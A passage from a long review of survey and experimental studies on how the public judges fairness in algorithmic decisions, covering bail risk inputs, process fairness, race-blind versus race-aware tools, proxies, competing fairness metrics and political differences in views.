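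General questions also don't require anyone to choose between fairness metrics, which often conflict, as the previous section showed. Suppose one version of the system wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims in every group, while another refuses 2% in one group and 3% in another. The second makes fewer mistakes in every group but distributes them unequally. A person who is "uncomfortable with AI" might prefer either. To find out, the insurer would have to describe both versions, including who could appeal and to whom, and ask people which they would want to decide their own claim if they didn't yet know which group they belonged to.

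## Which information do people think an algorithm may use?

General survey questions give designers little guidance, but people can also judge individual design choices, and researchers have often asked them which facts about a person a model may use. Much of this work concerns American courts. Of the 39 studies Starke and colleagues reviewed, eleven dealt with criminal justice, most prominently with predicting risk before trial.

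### Ten inputs to a bail decision

Defendants who fill in the COMPAS questionnaire answer questions about much more than crime. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States on ten kinds of information the questionnaire collects. Of the respondents, 196 were experienced Mechanical Turk workers, and the other 380 came from a survey firm's panel that roughly matched the US population in sex, education and politics.

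Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release before trial. For each input, they saw a sample question and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that using the information was fair. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out neutral ones.

| Input | Sample question, shortened | Fair | Unfair |
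|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Misdemeanour or felony? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How many parole violations? | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills? | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Able to "sweet talk" people? | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Much crime nearby? | 30% | 64% |
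| Criminal history of family and friends | How many friends ever arrested? | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Often feel left out? | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | Usual high-school grades? | 21% | 71% |

Most of these workers rejected half of the ten inputs, even though none of the ten is a trait such as race or sex. A court that removed only legally protected traits would therefore still use much of the information people object to. The panel ranked the inputs similarly, but its members agreed less with one another and were more likely to call an input fair.

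To find out why, the researchers asked participants to rate each input, again on a seven-point scale, on eight properties drawn from law, philosophy and social science. Courts, for example, require evidence to be relevant and reliable. Luck egalitarians, who hold that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck, care whether a person could have chosen differently. The last column shows how one extra point on a property changed the odds that a participant would call the input fair, if the other ratings stayed the same.

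| Property | Statement that participants rated | Change in odds of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to this decision | × 2.47 |
| Causing the outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volitionality | The person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
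| Causing a vicious circle | Using it can cause a vicious circle | × 0.84 |
| Causing disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | no clear effect |
| Caused by group membership | It can result from belonging to such a group | no clear effect |

A participant with a 50% chance of calling an input fair would have a 71% chance if she rated it one point more relevant, but only a 54% chance if she rated it one point more voluntary. The two properties closest to discrimination made no detectable difference. The survey did not include race or sex as inputs, however, so this result does not mean that people are indifferent to discrimination.

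The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the eight ratings whether a participant would call an input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the workers' answers.

Because one model worked for most people, including people who disagreed with each other, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people largely share a moral rule but disagree about the facts they apply it to. For example, two people might both oppose using irrelevant information but disagree about whether having friends with criminal records leads a person into trouble. Participants disagreed most about cause and effect, especially about whether an input results from group membership or harms protected groups. On this view, better evidence could settle some disputes about fairness.

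The evidence for this hopeful conclusion is weaker than one might infer from the 88% figure. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, repeated the bail survey and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid, with 2,157 workers. The child-protection inputs came from the Allegheny tool. Ratings of the eight properties again predicted people's verdicts, with 78% to 88% accuracy depending on the domain, and a model trained on one domain was about 80% accurate in the others. However, in most domains and in the original survey's data, relevance alone predicted verdicts about as well as all eight properties together.

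Relevance might predict verdicts so well because people treat "relevant" as another word for "fair", in which case the model shows little more than that people answer consistently. Albach tested this by replacing relevance with a statement that the input would make decisions more accurate. Predictions got worse in every domain except hospital care, so some people probably had treated the words as synonyms. But in most domains the accuracy rating still predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties combined. The main exceptions came when Albach excluded white respondents from the hospital survey and men from the insurance survey.

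People may also reach a verdict first and find reasons afterwards. Someone who dislikes questions about friends may call the questions unfair, irrelevant and unreliable all at once. Evidence that friends' arrests predict missed court dates might not change that person's mind. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but this check can't detect a verdict that people reach unprompted.

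### Turning votes into a limit on the model

A court could simply drop every input that a majority rejects. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a stricter test, in which a person accepts a model only if she accepts every input it uses. They call the resulting score process fairness:

process fairness = people who accept every input in the model / people asked

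People may change their minds about an input when they learn what it does, so the researchers ask three questions about each one: whether it is fair to use, whether it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes false alarms more common in one group than another. Each model therefore gets three scores. The answers about accuracy count only for inputs that raise accuracy in the data, and the answers about disparity count only for inputs that raise disparity.

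In an early trial in 2016, reported in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether an algorithm may use each of nine inputs from ProPublica's Florida data. At first, 95% accepted prior offences, 44% age, 26% gender and 21% race. If the input made predictions more accurate, acceptance rose to 61% for age, 55% for gender and 42% for race. If it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment, acceptance fell below its initial level, to 83% for prior offences, 32% for age, 24% for gender and 17% for race.

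In a hypothetical example, ten people vote on which of three inputs a model may use. People 1 to 9 accept prior offences, people 4 to 10 accept job history, and people 1 to 5 accept age. If age makes the model more accurate, people 6 and 7 accept it too. If age makes false alarms more common in one racial group, only people 1 to 3 accept it. Nobody changes their vote on the other two inputs.

| Inputs used | Correct predictions | Accept at first | Accept if age raises accuracy | Accept if age raises disparity |
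|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Job history | 59% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Age | 60% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Prior offences and job history | 65% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prior offences and age | 67% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Job history and age | 62% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| All three | 68% | 20% | 40% | 0% |

If the designer requires 60% acceptance, the most accurate model that qualifies on the first vote uses prior offences and job history. At 50%, age replaces job history rather than being added to the model, because everyone who accepts age also accepts prior offences, but few accept both age and job history. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues saw a similar switch in the Florida data, where age replaced inputs that more people accepted. On the accuracy vote, prior offences and age become the best choice even at 60%, but age drops out again on the disparity vote.

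With nine inputs there are 512 possible models, few enough to test them all. With thirty there are more than a billion, so the researchers used a faster search that came close to the best answer wherever they could check it. In the 2016 trial, 95% of people accepted a model that used only prior offences and was right 63% of the time, while only 12% accepted the most accurate model, which was right 68% of the time.

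Those five points of accuracy amount to 50 more correct predictions per 1,000 defendants, but the survey questions didn't include the size of the gain, so "more accurate" could have meant one extra correct prediction or fifty. People also considered accuracy and disparity separately. Their answers therefore don't show whether, in the example above, they would accept the use of age if it raised both, a situation a designer may well face.

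Requiring people to accept every input also makes the score unsuitable for very large models. Someone with a 1% chance of objecting to each input would have about a 0.03% chance of accepting all 800 variables in the Allegheny records. A designer would have to ask about broad categories instead, and people might accept "health records" without realising that this included a parent's psychiatric diagnosis.

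### Blind and aware models

Many people who reject race as an input also want to avoid harming Black defendants, and these aims can conflict. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested what happens when people learn of the conflict. In July 2020 they asked 1,009 people, representative of the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, to choose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial. Half chose between a race-blind tool and one that used race, and the other half chose between a gender-blind tool and one that used gender.

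Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Only about 60 people answered each version, so these percentages are approximate.

Other participants first read a short argument, attributed to experts, for using the trait. According to the race version, police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous. A blind tool would ignore this difference and overestimate his risk. According to the gender version, a blind tool would overestimate the risk that women pose, because women commit less violent crime. After reading either argument, people were on average close to neutral between the tools. Separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers changed their answers by similar amounts.

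Another group saw hypothetical release rates. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the aware tool released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants. Support for the aware tool rose as it released more of these defendants. When it released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool did, people answered almost exactly like those given no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people assume by default that using race will harm Black defendants.

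If that is right, the first answer is a poor guide for a court where the assumption is false. Anyone who cited the 90% to justify a blind tool that jails more Black defendants would be using people's votes to defend a harm that many of them wanted to prevent.

But the informed answer depends on who provides the information. Participants read an argument for using race but none against it, and learned nothing about the effect on public safety. A passage about how officials might abuse racial data could have moved them the other way. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 80 people, found that the type of chart also changed how fair people thought a prediction was.

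Some people also object to using race whatever the result. When Nyarko and colleagues offered two reasons for blinding, only a quarter of the uninformed participants chose protecting disadvantaged defendants. The rest chose the principle that it is wrong to categorise people by race or gender. Even they became more open to the aware tool after reading the argument, though less than the others did. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues also found that people generally preferred a race-blind bail model even when it led to unequal accuracy or release rates.

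The answer people give once informed should guide design if the information is true of the system in question, gives the size of its effects and includes the best arguments on both sides. Time to discuss the information would also help. van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, had crowdworkers vote on inputs, discuss them in groups of three and vote again. Some changed their minds, although a few inputs remained borderline. People's first answer is still useful because a court can learn from it what it would have to explain to the public.

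It is less clear what persuaded people in the Nyarko experiment. The argument about arrests concerns outcomes for Black defendants, but it also implies that a race-blind tool misjudges individuals. Many people who preferred the race-aware tool wrote that it would predict better, and almost none said they wanted it to release more Black defendants. Information about release rates alone never raised support for the race-aware tool as much as the argument did.

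A newer study fits this interpretation. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people in the United States about algorithms for hiring or bail decisions. Some read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally. Others read about one that favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups when people had similar qualifications or criminal records. On average, participants preferred equal treatment in both settings. For bail, they rated favouring marginalised groups no better than favouring privileged ones. Opinions differed by race for bail and by politics for hiring. Telling participants about historical injustice made no difference.

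In the Nyarko experiment, using race could correct a misleading arrest record. In the Lima experiment, the algorithm gave one of two similar people an advantage. People may accept the correction but reject the advantage, although no experiment has yet compared the two with everything else held equal.

Nyarko and colleagues suggest building two models from past cases, one with the protected trait and one without, and using the first only if it gives better results for the disadvantaged group. Whether US law permits this is uncertain. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk tool to use gender to improve accuracy, but did not decide whether this violated the constitutional right to equal protection. Lima and colleagues think an algorithm favouring marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States, given recent rulings against affirmative action in university admissions.

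### Why leaving a trait out does not remove it

A blind model can still treat groups differently if another input, called a proxy, carries information about the trait. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in group A live in the north of a city, but only 20 of the 100 in group B do. A lender that approves only people from the north will approve 80% of A and 20% of B without recording anyone's group.

Even prior offences, which nearly everyone accepts as an input, can be a proxy for race when a model counts them by arrests. Suppose two men each commit six offences, but police patrol one man's neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest him four times and the other man twice. A model that recommends jail after three arrests will treat them differently for the same behaviour. If the heavily patrolled neighbourhood is mostly Black, race affects the result even though the model never uses it.

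*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with biased data in which the researchers kept only the protected trait and the inputs that counted as fair. When they set the trait's weight to zero, the groups still received favourable decisions at different rates. Designers can also remove proxies for the trait, but Albach notes that accuracy falls as they remove more inputs.

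Another technique uses the trait during training to make outcomes more equal, but produces a rule that ignores it when making decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity* shows that this rule can still treat groups differently through correlated inputs, and can also discriminate between members of the same group. For example, an employer's rule designed to select more women without using applicants' sex might favor features common on women's résumés, which would help men with similar résumés and hurt women whose résumés are unusual.

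Leaving out a trait can make a model both less accurate and less fair. A research brief in UCLA Anderson Review considers an algorithm that uses medical records to decide who needs care. If the records alone produce balanced error rates across income groups, leaving out the patient's income group always makes the possible results worse, no matter how the designer weighs accuracy against fairness.

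Public votes are a poor way to find proxies, because participants in the bail survey agreed least on whether an input results from group membership or harms protected groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at predicting how an input will affect outcomes and say that it is better to measure this from data. In the Florida data and in New York police records of street stops, the inputs that people accepted carried little information about race, and models using them had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A court that let the public choose the inputs would still have to test the finished model for disparities, which would require recording defendants' race even if the model never used it.

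## Which statistical definition of fairness do people prefer?

A court that tests its model for disparities has to decide which disparities count, because the common fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ between groups. Several research teams have asked members of the public to choose. Participants favoured demographic parity in one experiment, equal false positive rates in another and counterfactual fairness in a third. Much of the disagreement arose because the teams asked quite different questions.

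### Demographic parity against equal error rates

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's preferred metric from their judgments of individual cases. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw ten imaginary people, with colours marking their race and sex, and each person's actual outcome alongside two algorithms' predictions. Both algorithms made the same number of mistakes overall. The worker picked the one that seemed more discriminatory, explained why, and went on to another pair, up to 20 times.

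The researchers compared these choices with four metrics: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. A single choice is weak evidence of which metric a person is following, because several metrics may rate the same algorithm as less fair. In simulations, identifying the metric took at least 600 tests picked at random from the 9,262 possible. A program therefore chose each new test based on the person's earlier answers, which reduced the number needed to about 20.

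The program starts by giving each metric a probability of 25%. It also allows for inconsistent answers. Suppose that, for a certain pair, someone who follows demographic parity would pick algorithm 1 as more discriminatory 80% of the time, and someone who follows any of the other metrics would do so 40% of the time. If a worker picks algorithm 1, the probability that she follows demographic parity rises to

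0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 40%

Four such answers in a row would raise it to 84%. The researchers matched a worker to a metric if that metric's final probability was above 80%.

By this standard, demographic parity matched 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4% in either. The researchers had expected the best match to be equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

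Demographic parity may have done well because it is the easiest metric to see. Participants could check it from the predictions alone, and one objected that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend. To check error rates, they had to compare every prediction with the true outcome and count the mistakes in each group. The researchers therefore tried a version that calculated and displayed the gap on each metric. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants for crime, but only nine of 20 for cancer, so the cancer result may depend more on the display.

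The main experiment's four metrics did not include equal false positive rates, which were central to the COMPAS dispute. The researchers also ran versions that replaced demographic parity with other metrics, including this one. They could not confidently match most participants in those versions with any metric, so it is unlikely that many people in the main experiment were really following false positive rates.

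Harrison and colleagues offered people that metric directly. They told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide bail for defendants charged with non-violent crimes. Each worker compared two models, and each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect but unequally in another. Bar charts showed the rates, some of which came from ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. One comparison looked like this:

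| | Correct predictions | Wrongly denied bail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 79% in one group, 53% in the other | 35% in both |
| Equal accuracy | 61% in both | 45% in one group, 24% in the other |

When the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, 54% preferred equal false positive rates and 15% preferred equal accuracy. When they disadvantaged Black defendants, the figures were 57% and 18%. The rest were unsure. In the version that disadvantaged white defendants, equal false positive rates also led demographic parity, by 47% to 16%. In the other version, neither had a clear lead.

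Harrison and colleagues suggest that the two teams' results may differ because they used different displays. The wording of their questions could also matter. Harrison and colleagues asked which model people would prefer to see in use, while Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, which may have drawn attention to whom each one singled out. In the bail comparison, the models also differed in overall accuracy. If the two groups were the same size, the model with equal false positive rates would be right 66% of the time and the other 61%. Some people may have chosen the more accurate model simply because they wanted fewer mistakes.

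Harrison and colleagues tested twelve versions of these comparisons and found no clear preference in nine. In each of those nine, at least 24% of participants preferred each option, so a court would disappoint a sizeable minority whichever it chose.

### Dividing a loan

When there is something to share out, people may apply a different idea of fairness, such as the equity norm in the lending studies mentioned earlier. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) told 200 Mechanical Turk workers about two people who had each applied for $50,000 to start a business, from a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend. The applicants differed only in their loan repayment rates, and each worker saw one of four pairs of rates. The workers rated how fair it would be to split the money in proportion to the rates, split it equally, or give it all to the applicant with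 the higher rate.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | How people rated the options |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Proportional highest, then equal, then all to one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional above both others |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional and all to one both above equal |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional above equal, no other clear difference |

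The proportional split applies what some computer scientists call calibrated fairness, which means rewarding people in proportion to merit. Despite the name, this is different from the calibration of risk scores, and it does not compare groups.

Saxena and colleagues note that they tested the outcomes that fairness definitions allow, not the definitions themselves. For example, one definition requires only that a weaker applicant never be favoured over a stronger one. All three splits satisfy it, so people's preference for the proportional split is not evidence against that definition.

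The result is also hard to apply when a loan can't be divided. An applicant who needs $50,000 to open a shop may have no use for $18,182. A lottery weighted by repayment rate would give the applicant with the 70% rate about a 64% chance of the full amount, but the workers didn't rate lotteries. They might have found lending by chance absurd, even though each applicant's expected amount would be the same as in the split they preferred.

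### Choosing a metric for each feature

Luo and colleagues gave people much more freedom. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, 26 potential loan applicants without AI expertise examined a credit model that used 20 features of each borrower. They chose which features to check for unfairness. For each one, they could pick from eight metrics or devise their own, and say how large a departure from perfect fairness they would accept. Nobody was told how the model would rate them personally, so self-interest had less influence on their choices.

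The participants produced 128 pairings of a feature with a metric:

| Metric | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A custom rule | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equal error rates | 10 |
| Two other metrics, together | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as their savings. Consistency requires similar applicants to receive similar decisions. Most of the custom rules combined existing metrics such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

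Participants often chose a metric to suit the feature, and 20 of the 26 used more than one. AI experts more often apply the same metric to every feature. Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice for age, because many participants thought a borrower's age had nothing to do with repayment and that changing it should not change the decision. For the number of dependents, conditional statistical parity was among the most common choices. One participant thought a bank could reasonably look at whether someone with many dependents also had a higher salary or more savings. For foreign worker status, the most common choice was equal error rates.

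The participants also looked well beyond legally protected traits when choosing which features to check. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, chosen by 21 people each, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone. One participant called this item "just nonsense". A lender that checked only for differences by gender and age would miss the complaint that it rejects people for trivial reasons.

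Nobody chose demographic parity, even though it had done so well in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. One reason may be that the four metrics Srivastava and colleagues tested all compared groups, while Luo and colleagues also offered metrics that compare individuals. Participants in the credit study also read about each metric's strengths and limitations, which could have put them off demographic parity. They had far longer to consider what it ignores, such as whether an applicant can repay.

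Even this list of metrics did not suit everyone. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but excluded four from the analysis because they thought a fair model was simply one that judged applicants by their ability to afford the loan. Three of the remaining 26 wanted the model to stop using certain features. These views are about what goes into a decision, so a metric that compares outcomes cannot capture them directly.

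*Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), a study of hiring, also reports that people thought an algorithm fairer when it was described as blind to traits such as age, gender and race than when no fairness criterion was given. The other criteria in the study did not raise perceived fairness as much. Applicants may therefore give an employer little credit for announcing that it equalises selection rates, even if the policy helps them.

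### How large a gap people accept

The participants in the credit study mostly set strict limits. For the most common pairings of metric and attribute, the average limits were 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, 4.75% for the same metric on telephones, 3.5% for conditional statistical parity on dependents, and 3.2% for equal error rates on foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues contrast these with two conventions experts often use, a 10% difference and the 80% rule, which they treat as a 20% deviation.

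The averages come from very few people. Only three set the limit for dependents, at 0.5%, 5% and 5%. Individual limits also varied widely, with some people accepting no gap on certain features and one accepting 40% on both gender and foreign-worker status.

The contrast with the 80% rule is also smaller than it looks, because that rule limits the ratio of approval rates. If a lender approves 50% of one group, it must approve at least 40% of the other, so the largest gap allowed is ten percentage points, not 20.

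Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the same percentage can mean different things under different metrics. A 5% limit on counterfactual fairness for age allows the decision to change for up to 50 of every 1,000 applicants when only their recorded age changes. A 5% limit on equal opportunity allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the approval rates of qualified people in two groups. Because the first limit counts individuals and the second compares group averages, neither is stricter in general.

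Very strict limits can also be hard to check. Suppose a model truly approves 70% of qualified applicants in both groups, and an auditor samples 100 qualified applicants from each group. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3.2 percentage points in over half of such audits. With samples of 10,000 per group, a gap that large would almost never occur. A lender that adopts a strict limit therefore needs a large sample or a rule that allows for chance.

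Participants could ask for a strict limit without giving anything up. Some first asked for perfect fairness, then accepted a looser limit when they considered what was feasible. They might have loosened it further if reducing a gap from ten points to three had meant refusing 200 more people who would have repaid. Even so, the study is some evidence that borrowers may not accept a ten-point gap just because experts commonly do. To choose a limit, a lender would need a much larger survey that states the trade-offs.

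### When people see that groups differ

People may judge a gap differently if they think there is a good reason for it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races, labelled A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated three possible versions of the final system:

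| Version | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both to the higher figure | 88% | 88% |
| Set both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keep the difference | 88% | 78% |

Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the difference. They rated it clearly above setting both groups at the average, but the evidence that they rated it above raising both groups to the higher figure was statistically weak.

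That last comparison is puzzling, because raising both groups to the higher figure would help patients of Race B without hurting those of Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treat the separate models' performance as a reference point. People might also have doubted that one system could reach 88% for a group whose own model had reached only 78%. A hospital should not use the ratings to justify withholding an improvement that would harm no one.

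The researchers also varied the amount of training data for each race. When the group with better results had three or 20 times as much data, participants did not clearly prefer any version. When the group with worse results had that much more data, they gave significantly higher ratings to keeping the difference in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that participants were reasoning about causes. Poor results for a group with little data may be due to how the developers collected it, whereas poor results for a group with plenty of data may mean that its cancers are harder to detect.

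This reasoning is sensible, but the amount of data doesn't establish the cause. A hospital could have 20 times as many records for one race and still get poor results for those patients because doctors had often misdiagnosed them. Nobody told the participants the true cause, so the study shows how people react to a clue about it.

The sample limits the conclusion further. Tong and colleagues recruited through mailing lists in the electrical engineering and computer science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers removed many others for inconsistent or careless answers. Of the 85 who remained, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. People who know that some prediction tasks are harder than others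 may be more willing to accept a gap in accuracy than the patients who would receive the less accurate diagnoses.

Other experiments suggest that people's views also depend on who benefits from unequal treatment. Saxena and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with 1,800 new participants and stated each applicant's race. People still rated the proportional split above giving one applicant everything. But when one applicant had a much higher repayment rate, they rated giving him everything above an equal split only if he was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

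In the bail experiment, 81% of participants called a race-blind model mostly or completely fair when it released more Black defendants than white ones, compared with 51% when it released more white defendants. Harrison and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. These results suggest that people sometimes take a group's history of disadvantage into account. However, Lima and colleagues found that information about historical injustice changed nothing, which is a reason not to assume that people always do.

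### Accuracy against equality

So far the choice has mostly been between kinds of equality, but people may also care how often a system is right. Srivastava and colleagues asked participants in a separate survey which of three algorithms was ethically most desirable:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
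| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The medical versions concerned skin cancer or flu symptoms, and the criminal versions concerned jail time or bail. People gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality in the higher-stakes versions, which were skin cancer and jail time. Treating bail as lower stakes than jail time is debatable, since a defendant who cannot pay bail may wait for trial in jail.

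This does not show that people stop caring about equality when lives are at stake. The most equal algorithm is worse for both women and men than the most accurate one, so even someone who cared only about women would reject it. Only the middle algorithm is better for women and worse for men. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would make 10 fewer mistakes about the women and 70 more about the men than the most accurate algorithm. People might accept a loss of overall accuracy more readily if it brought a large gain to the group that was worse off.

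Some people may not choose a fairness metric at all when they have other options. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) studied preferences for a job-matching system and grouped participants with similar answers. The two largest groups made up 89% of the sample and were interested only in performance. One emphasised precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the other specificity, the share of actual negatives that the model identifies. Participants in the three smaller groups generally cared about fairness. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's preferences could leave this minority with no influence.

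Equality between groups is also not enough to make a model seem fair. In the bail experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but not being very fair. One participant thought that a model that wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group was unbiased but that its error rate was too high. Designers therefore have to report how common mistakes are as well as how they compare across groups.

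### Why the studies disagree

The five main studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 200 online workers | Predictions and true outcomes for ten people at a time | Demographic parity: 80% for crime, 73% for cancer |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 online workers | Charts of two imperfect bail models | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy: 54–57% against 15–18% |
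| Saxena and colleagues | 200 online workers, then 1,800 more | Ways to divide $50,000 | A split in proportion to repayment rates |
| Luo and colleagues | 26 potential loan applicants | Metrics, with explanations and results from a credit model | Counterfactual fairness in 31 of 128 pairings, demographic parity in none |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 people, mostly with technical knowledge | Accuracy figures for two races | Equal accuracy, but often the existing difference when groups differed |

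Some of the disagreement comes from using different names for the same measure. In the bail experiment, a false positive was a wrongful denial of bail, so equal false positive rates amounted to equal opportunity, which participants in the credit study chose for 20 pairings. In both studies, many participants wanted to protect qualified people from being refused more often because of their group.

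Participants could also choose only among the definitions each study offered. Counterfactual fairness was available only in the credit study, and the main experiment by Srivastava and colleagues did not include equal false positive rates. The loan experiment gave participants one main fact about each applicant, the repayment rate, which made it natural to divide the money on that basis. The result does not show that the same people would also want a proportional rule for bail or cancer treatment.

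The answer also depends on whether people judge cases, allocations or formulas. When ten people appear on a screen, viewers can easily see that an algorithm has flagged only Black women, which can look discriminatory even if each prediction was right. One participant in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues wondered, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" A formula does not show who the people are, but explaining it can make clear that demographic parity ignores whether they qualify.

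People may therefore favour a metric in small examples but reject its effects at scale. If skin cancer is much rarer in one group, demographic parity can force a hospital to flag many healthy people in that group, like the innocent people in the earlier fraud example. Participants in the cancer scenario were told that some groups were more likely to develop the disease, but they judged only ten people at a time and never saw this consequence. The 73% who followed demographic parity may not want a hospital to adopt it.

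The studies changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation matters. A useful experiment would present the same decision to different people as individual cases, group rates or a written rule, and tell some of them why the groups differ.

### What a designer can conclude

These studies do not justify claiming that the public supports demographic parity or any other metric. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the setting where a model will be used. But even for a single setting, people's choices can depend on what researchers show them, so a developer who wanted support for a particular metric could probably find a way of presenting the choice that favoured it.

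The studies are more useful as a guide to what a designer should find out and disclose. A lender should know how often its model refuses people who would repay, overall and in each group. It should also find out why any gap exists, because people may accept a gap that exists because repayment is harder to predict for one group but object to one that better data would remove. If it asks borrowers to choose between models, it should show them realistic results from those models and what would be lost by making the results more equal. It should also check features that aren't legally protected if borrowers object to them.

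A majority vote would still leave many people dissatisfied. Harrison and colleagues advise data scientists to make their choices visible, so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model at all. Surveys should ask that question too. In the comparison between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, 66% of participants preferred a human judge to either model when the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants, and 81% did when they disadvantaged white defendants. Many valued a judge's ability to consider each case individually. However, the charts showed error rates only for the models, so participants had to imagine the judge's mistakes. To get a better-informed answer, a court would have to measure its judges' decisions in the same way and show the results next to the model's.

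## Whose answers differ, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Even if a court published its judges' error rates next to a model's, the people it asked might answer differently from their neighbours, and might give a different answer themselves a week later.

### Politics and personal experience

In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 people in the United States to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of eight inputs from ProPublica's Florida data. Participants also gave their age, gender, race, education and politics, and said whether they had attended a bail hearing, served on a jury or worked in law.

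Across all eight inputs, only respondents' politics had a clear link with their ratings. Each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" was associated with a rating 0.24 points higher, or almost one point between the two ends. Age, gender, race and education had no clear overall effect. Similarly, in Albach's earlier survey of six kinds of decision, only 21 of 4,536 possible links between a rating and a respondent's gender, race or education were statistically significant.

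The results for single inputs are more varied:

| Input | One step more conservative | Has attended a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | +0.21 | no clear effect |
| Description of the charge | +0.21 | no clear effect |
| Degree of the charge | +0.21 | no clear effect |
| Juvenile felonies | +0.35 | −0.82 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | +0.41 | −0.70 |
| Age | +0.22 | no clear effect |
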